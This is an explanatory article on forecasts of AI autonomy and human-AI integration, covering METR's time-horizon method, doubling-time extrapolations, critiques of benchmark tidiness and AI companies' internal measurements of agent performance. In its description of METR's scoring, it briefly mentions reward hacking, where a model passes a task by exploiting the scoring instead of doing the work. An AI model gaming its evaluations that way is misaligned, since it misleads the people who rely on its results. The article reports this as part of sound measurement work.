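# Near-term forecasts of AI autonomy and human-AI integration

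## What is being forecast, and what makes a claim testable

Forecasts of AI autonomy predict how much work artificial intelligence systems will do with little or no human help. Forecasts of human-AI integration predict how far people will build these systems into their jobs, daily lives and bodies. Near-term forecasts, which run to about 2030, come from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, nonprofit research groups, academics and specialist forecasters. Most concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now equip these models to carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions.

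Readers will be able to check many of these predictions within a few years, if the wording is precise enough. One person could say that "AI will work autonomously by 2027" has already come true, and another could still deny it well into the 2030s, without either being wrong about the facts.

### AI agents and the meanings of autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web, to reach a goal. The term has no settled definition, a problem that has frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of "agent". The definition here is close to the one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which depends on whether a system has tools it can act with. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes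 agents as systems that achieve complex goals autonomously. That definition requires researchers to judge a system's autonomy before counting it as an agent, whereas a tool-based definition lets them identify agents first and then measure how autonomous they are.

"Autonomy" itself covers at least three quantities, and forecasters often slide between them.

One quantity being forecast is the length of task an AI system can complete. The usual measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the measurements. A time horizon expresses how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that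 it does not mean the time an agent can act autonomously, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be left alone for 16 hours. The same document states that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

Another is the share of work a system finishes without anyone stepping in. This is the most useful sense of "autonomy", and measuring it requires records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Such figures depend heavily on whether "completed" includes tasks in which a person helped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, in OpenAI's data for January to July, more than half of the successful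 four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Autonomy can also mean permission, or what people allow a system to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses the word only in this sense and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Its five levels, from least to most autonomous, are defined by the user's role. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator shares the work with it; a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads; an approver signs off; an observer watches. A simple program that runs calculations in the background all day therefore ranks higher on this scale than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

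The three can move separately even within one product. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and for around 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. These figures are not directly comparable, since the time horizon measures task difficulty and Anthropic's figures measure running time. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

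Anthropic interprets the gap as a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people give them. That is plausible, but METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, so part of the gap may exist because the benchmark overstates what models could do on the job.

### Integration at work, in daily life and in the body

Integration at work is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers can measure how many firms use AI, what share of tasks workers hand over to it, or what share of output comes from a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, attributes to Claude more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Such figures generalize poorly from one occupation to another. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of traffic from its business customers, and no other field accounted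 for more than a few percent.

Integration in daily life includes asking a chatbot for advice, keeping one for company, or wearing a device that listens and responds. The relevant measures are the number of regular users, their hours of use and what they rely on the system for. Integration in the body means implants, especially brain-computer interfaces, in which electrodes pick up signals from the brain and software translates them into cursor movement or speech. For these, the relevant measures are how many people have a device, how well it works and how safe it remains over the years.

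Progress in one of these areas is weak evidence about the others. A better coding agent may reach millions of programmers in a week, but it does not shorten the years that surgeons must follow their patients. Anthropic, which expects very fast progress in AI research, also concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

### The vocabulary of forecasts

Forecasters rarely give just one date. When several of them answer the same question, the usual summary is the *median*, or middle answer. If five people name 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2031, and the outlier at 2060 does not make it later. For one person, the median is the date that they think the event is equally likely to happen before or after.

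A *probability interval* shows how unsure a forecaster is. An 80% interval of 2028 to 2045 means the forecaster gives the event an 80% chance of happening between those years and a 20% chance of happening outside them or never. Measurements have a similar range, called a confidence interval, which can be just as wide. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

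A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met, as in "if no government restricts AI training, there is a 40% chance of X by 2029." If a government does restrict training, nobody can score the forecast.

*Resolution* means deciding whether a forecast came true, using a rule fixed beforehand. A workable rule might resolve a forecast as "yes" if METR publishes a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any public model by 31 December 2027. Many predictions lack such a rule. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tries to make a prediction of artificial general intelligence more precise, warns that some kinds of automation could be messy and slow to judge, and that public evidence could lag if companies keep their strongest systems in-house.

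*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, since a person who gave 70% to something that didn't happen may still be perfectly calibrated.

### Measurements, extrapolations, forecasts, targets and speculation

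These terms apply to forecasts proper, but much of what circulates as a forecast is something else.

A measurement records what someone observed, using a method that others can inspect, but it still involves choices. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

An extrapolation extends a measured trend. If a time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d). The formula doesn't explain why the doubling would continue. It also treats all doublings as equivalent, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

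A forecast adds a judgement about how likely the outcome is, after weighing the trend against whatever might break it.

A company target is a statement of intent, so it is good evidence of where the company will spend its money but weaker evidence of what will exist by the target date. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company had succeeded "according to its own metrics". The definition specifies no success rate, so it is consistent with OpenAI's later figure of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

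A speculative claim goes beyond any measured trend, though it may still rest on a good argument.

### Five tests and three sentences

Five questions sort most statements about the future of AI:

1. Does the claim name a measure?
2. Does it give a date?
3. Does it give a probability?
4. Does it state the conditions it depends on?
5. Does it state the step from what people have measured to what it asserts?

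Claims that look rigorous usually fail to explain how the thing measured relates to the thing predicted. After METR published its first time-horizon results in 2025, many readers took them to confirm that AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study provides little evidence about such systems and, if anything, counts against the most aggressive forecasts. The readers had a measure and a trend, but no explanation of how success at self-contained software tasks would lead to the ability to do most jobs.

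The claim "METR measured a model at a 16-hour time horizon" refers to Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. The measure is explicit and the date is known, but the claim leaves out the error range, which a report of an observation needs just as a forecast needs a probability. METR reported "at least" 16 hours and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was then using. The conditions are that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are those of skilled people new to the project. With "at least" restored, the claim is testable. It needs no further step unless someone adds "so it can do two days of an employee's work", which METR expressly denies.

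The claim "Models will do week-long tasks in 2027 if the trend holds" is harder to grade. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that, if the trend holds, AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks" in 2027. This forecast includes a date and a condition, and it implies a measure. The table reproduces the arithmetic, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and using the two doubling times that Anthropic mentions, the recent four months and the older seven.

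| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Four working weeks (160 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |

So the claim follows from the trend for most, but not all, readings of "weeks". The starting point is also uncertain. If the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, the dates in the four-month column would be about five months later. If it was 66 hours, the model could already do a week-long task at release. These figures are all for 50% reliability, which Anthropic mentions in a footnote. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. That is a quarter of its 50% figure, or two doublings, so the dates for 80%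 reliability would be at least eight months later.

The sentence doesn't include a probability. "If the trend holds, the horizon will reach a week" is close to true by definition, since reaching a week is part of what holding would mean. The uncertainty is all about whether the trend will hold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the trend a 60% chance of continuing and gives models only a 10% chance of reaching week-long tasks if it breaks. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. Another person who accepts the same conditional claim and the same 10% estimate, but gives the trend a 20% chance of continuing, gets 28%. Anthropic describes ways the trend could stall, including diminishing returns and shortages of chips or electricity, and calls a stall unlikely, but doesn't say how unlikely in numbers.

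Benchmark results also don't establish how long a task AI can handle in the workplace. Naam calculates that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success in the company's real research are about 16 minutes long, one thirty-third of what an extrapolation from benchmarks gives. The ratio depends on his adjustments to OpenAI's data, but METR itself had warned of a gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model may well reach a one-week time horizon on METR's chart before people can give it that much open-ended work.

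The third sentence, "people will merge with AI by 2045", gives a date but doesn't define its terms. "Merge" might mean a brain implant, a wearable assistant worn constantly, or a mind that runs partly on a computer. "People" might mean a few hundred patients or most of humanity. On the weakest reading, the prediction has arguably come true already, since some paralysed patients control computers through implants whose software uses machine learning. No measured trend leads to the outcome described by the strongest reading. The prediction also lacks a probability, conditions, and any account of how a device that decodes intended movements would lead to a merger of minds.

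The claim about 2045 could still be true, because the tests only concern how much support a statement has and whether anyone could find out if it was wrong. A 2019 remark that computers would one day write most of a software company's code would have failed nearly all of them, yet by Anthropic's own count this has happened there. A claim that can be tested may also prove false. Redwood Research worked out what Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 would require and said it expected events to clearly falsify the prediction by the middle of 2027. It also noted that the prediction's probability was unclear, because some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", sounded like more than 50% and others did not. Nobody can set such a deadline for the merger with AI until its proponents say what would count as a merger.

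## Trends in the length of task that AI completes alone

Many near-term forecasts of AI autonomy, including Anthropic's forecast of week-long tasks in 2027, extend a single trend, the growth of METR's time horizon. The measurements begin with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds. By late 2026, the best public models were reportedly completing tasks that take a person a working week.

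METR announced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It chose to measure the length of tasks because it observed that AI agents often have the skill for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together. Longer jobs should then be harder for them even when no single step is harder. METR's results fitted this idea, since the time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

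### How METR turns attempts into a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task.

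These lengths have at least two biases. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who does it every day, because the contractors see each project for the first time. Leaving out failed attempts biases the figures downward, because the people who give up on a hard task might have taken the longest to finish it.

METR then connects the model to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and passes back the results of its actions. The model makes six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which a model passes a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the scores.

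Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, and P(t) is the chance that the model completes it. H is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8, which is H × 2^(−1.386/β).

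Finally, METR plots log₂ H against release date for the models that set a record when they came out, and fits a straight line through them:

log₂ H = a + (release date) / d

The slope, 1/d, is the number of doublings per day, so d is the doubling time in days.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but according to METR its chance of success varies from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore have helped with only about a third of the tasks.

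### What the curve implies about reliability

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs, but the logistic curve allows rough estimates of the task length an AI can handle at higher rates. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and Naam reads its 80% horizon from METR's chart as 4 hours. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so cutting the task length to a quarter multiplies the odds by four. On a logistic curve, this means the odds are inversely proportional to task length throughout. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the curve gives horizons of 1 hour 47 minutes at 90% success (odds of 9 to 1), 51 minutes at 95%, and just under 10 minutes at 99%.

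The example is only illustrative, because 16 hours is a lower bound and nobody has measured the model's 99% horizon. The result is also sensitive to the inputs, since an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would lower the 99% horizon to about 4 minutes.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. With these inputs, the same arithmetic gives an absurd 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The true figure must be far higher, because much weaker models had almost perfect scores on METR's shortest tasks in early 2025. METR fits a curve with just two parameters to tasks of every length, so its shape in the middle is weak evidence about success rates on the shortest and longest tasks.

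METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons but followed a similar trend. Individual models can depart from that pattern. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5, which set the record at 50%, did about as well as older models at 80%.

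### The models and the doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. Lee reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in April. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that cites The Decoder.

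| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
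| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon rose about ninetyfold in under three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The two models' intervals are far from overlapping, so measurement error can't explain the growth. Neighbouring models are harder to rank. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so these figures can't establish which of the two is better.

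The doubling time is harder to estimate because it depends on the trend line's start date and on which tasks METR uses. The next table lists the doubling times METR published in January, the yearly growth each one implies, and the month when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. That increase takes 3.8 doublings.

| Period and set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
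|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times | October 2027 |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times | March 2027 |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

The first and last dates are thirteen months apart, and all of the dates rest on METR's data. A forecaster who wants an early date can choose the period since 2024, but that period contains fewer models and METR gave no confidence interval for it. The confidence interval is 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure, and 162 to 223 days for the 196-day figure from the original tasks.

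Part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from a change in the tasks METR used. When METR revised the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for the earlier models and raising it for the later one made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had also moved to new testing software, but that explained relatively little of the change.

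The starting value adds as much uncertainty as the doubling time. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reaches 167 hours between July 2026 and November 2027, depending on where in the interval for Opus 4.6 the starting value falls.

A horizon of 167 hours also wouldn't mean that a model could do an employee's job for a month. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a working month consists of smaller jobs, some of which a model might have managed years earlier, along with meetings and changes of plan that no task in METR's set resembles.

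### The ceiling of the task set

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is above some value but not how far above. For the January revision, METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

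That still left only 31 long tasks. METR had human times for just five of them and relied on estimates for the others. According to Metavert, only five tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or more, so a single flawed task in that group could shift the result for a strong model. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned that the score for Opus 4.6 was very noisy. That score was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact.

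METR's correction of March 2026 came from the same weakness. The mistake concerned regularization, a penalty that statisticians add to keep a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models. METR explained that its results become more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of the tasks. The first five values in the table of models predate the fix, so the recent ones among them are probably somewhat too high.

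Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, objected when commentators announced that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that plenty of headroom remains if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, and METR has far more tasks around that length than around the model's 50% horizon. For the strongest models, the 80% trend may therefore be safer to extend, although it depends more on the fitted slope of the curve.

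METR's chart also leaves out some recent models. METR chooses which models to evaluate partly by how useful the result is for judging risks, and it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent releases without a published time horizon.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues with new results on longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a summary by The Information, a technology news outlet. According to that summary, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are presumably for METR's usual 50% success rate.

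This agrees well with the extrapolation at four months per doubling, which put a 40-hour horizon in September. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR changed its tasks again and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If the estimates for 40-hour tasks were off by a factor of two, the result would be off by one doubling.

Anthropic forecasts that AI will complete tasks that take "weeks" in 2027, which now requires only one or two more doublings of the task horizon. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would become 80 hours in March 2027 and 160 hours in June. Even at 196 days per doubling, the slowest pace on METR's chart, the horizon would reach 80 hours by June, which would be enough to meet the forecast.

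### Checks from other measurements

If the growth in time horizons were a quirk of METR's tasks, other measures of ability would probably not keep pace with it. The most useful comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes it as a single scale that combines many benchmarks, so that one can compare models over time even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

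Epoch estimates that the best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version and finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, and OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is one every 111 days. The first nearly matches METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and the second is close to the 3.6 months in the November update.

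The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since the five-point rule comes from METR's own sample of models. The index does add evidence that ability across a wide range of tests kept rising steadily through 2026, when METR's chart had become hard to read. It also suggests that Claude Mythos Preview was a smaller leap than it seemed. Marcus, citing an earlier graph by Naam, notes that the model was close to the ECI trend.

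Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applied the same approach to Anthropic's internal version of the index. He estimated that the most powerful models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to the estimate of a working week from METR's new tasks.

METR reports similar exponential trends in domains other than software, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field two orders of magnitude behind software would trail by between six and seven doublings, or about two years and five months at 131 days per doubling.

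### Exponential growth or something faster

A straight line on METR's chart means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. When METR introduced the measure, it compared this exponential trend with two alternatives for models released up to March 2025. One was linear, with the horizon growing by the same number of minutes each year. The other was hyperbolic, with doublings coming faster until the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. METR found that the exponential fitted much better than either. It rejected an S-shaped trend, which would flatten out, because it had seen no sign of slowing. With data from only the rising part of such a curve, small differences in the measurements would lead to very different predictions of where it levels off.

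That comparison ended before most of the rapid growth shown in the table of models. The first evidence that growth is speeding up is the fall in doubling time, from 196 days over the whole period to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either gradual acceleration or a single switch to a steeper exponential around 2024 would produce this pattern, and the two lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

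A one-time speedup could plausibly come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers have used it to make much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics. Spending on a new method can grow quickly while it is a small share of the budget. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget, and progress might then slow again.

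The theoretical argument for acceleration compares AI with people. A competent person is also less likely to succeed at longer jobs, but the decline is slow, and given enough time many people can finish work that takes years. If a model's success rate came to decline no faster than a person's, there would be no length at which people were reliable and the model was not, so a horizon measured against people would have no upper limit. The horizon's growth would have to become faster than exponential before that point. Fithian's finding that the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours was harder for models than the step from 3 minutes to 30 counts somewhat against this argument, at least for the lengths METR has tested well.

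AI might also speed up its own development. In early November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that progress on the company's internal capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

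The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. But he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased internal models rule this reading out, because including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier itself.

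If the acceleration is real, it may also compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. A simple series shows how such a result can arise. If one doubling of the horizon took four months and each later one took three quarters as long as the last (3 months, 2.25 months and so on), the horizon would become infinite after 16 months. If each doubling took 95% as long as the last, this would take 80 months. Nobody has measured this ratio, and a small error in it moves the date by years.

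The latest public figure gives little support to continuous acceleration. If doubling times had kept getting shorter after January 2026, a measurement in November should have been below 89 days. The reported figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is shorter than the long-run doubling time but longer than METR's estimate for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so comparing them can't establish whether growth is accelerating. A steady exponential with a doubling time of around four months remains a reasonable description of public models up to late 2026.

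### Do tidy tasks overstate ability?

Every number so far comes from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The writer Nathan Witkin considers this a fatal flaw. In *Against the METR graph*, he argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative sample of people. Much of his case comes from METR's own paper, which listed ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring leaves little room for judgement about what makes a good answer. No task requires working with or against anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe penalties for mistakes.

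METR had also scored its tasks for such "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The criticism is fair about the wording of the headlines, but the 30% figure comes from models released up to early 2025. The best of these had horizons of about an hour, so they would have failed at many longer tasks even if those had been tidy.

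METR accepts most of the objection. It writes in its FAQ that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economic work and that agents did worse on messier ones. Its later research found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Such a test might accept code that runs correctly but that no colleague would want to maintain. METR therefore denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs, but it defends the trend, which has looked similar at different success rates and in different domains.

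Since then METR has tried to measure less tidy work directly, for example with the "expenditure horizon" it proposed in July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much an AI agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same, and the agent is cheaper only below it.

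METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

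At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, which is the same order of magnitude as the time horizons of the strongest models in early 2026. The figure comes from a contest where progress was open-ended and most human ideas had failed. But it is only one contest, with a precise numerical score, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

In the November update, the tasks that depend on judgement had no such score. METR's staff could use none of the AI-designed evaluations, but METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks but welcomed METR's move towards them. METR has too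 few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, so nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for them.

Tidy tasks could distort the level of the time horizon or its growth, and the difference matters for forecasts because an error in the level only delays the predicted date. According to Naam, an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the newcomers whom METR times, so a horizon of 40 hours might correspond to 4 hours of that expert's work. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days each, so a forecast for early 2027 would come true in the spring of 2028.

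Slower growth on real work would be a bigger problem for forecasts, because the delay would lengthen every year. Benchmark results alone can't show whether this is happening. With a horizon of 40 hours and the slope from the Mythos example, the logistic curve implies success on about 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI, however, estimates that its agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff give them, up from 23% in March. Naam argues from such company data that the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening.

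## Measurements from inside the AI companies

AI companies can observe how agents perform on real work assigned by the companies' own researchers, which benchmark designers can't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published figures on this in 2026. Each company chose what to measure and disclose, and each sells the systems it measured. But the figures cover AI research, the work whose automation matters most to forecasts of rapid progress.

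OpenAI distinguishes between the inputs to research (agents, data, people and computing power), the research process, and its output, better models. Many disputes about the figures start when someone treats a measurement of one as evidence about another. For example, a company could spend ten times as much on agents without its models improving any faster.

### How OpenAI scores its agents

For its September study, OpenAI looked at sessions from January to July 2026 in which members of its research organisation had given work to coding agents. An AI agent (an "agentic classifier") judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. METR times people doing many of its benchmark tasks, but nobody did so for the tasks in this study.

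These exclusions probably favour the agents, because the tasks that OpenAI could score were probably easier than the ones it couldn't. It is usually clear whether a bug fix works, while the answer to a vague research question may stay unclear for months.

The November study extends the series to October, using what Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls an updated methodology. Its headline figures count tasks that agents finished on their own, whereas the September success rates included tasks where a person stepped in. From March to October, unaided success doubled from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

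The averages hide large differences between types of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of work | Tasks agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
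| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

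Because of these differences, the overall rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose a quarter of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are inference code. The overall rate is then 0.25 × 79% + 0.75 × 25%, or 38.5%. If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, the rate rises to 52% even though no agent has improved.

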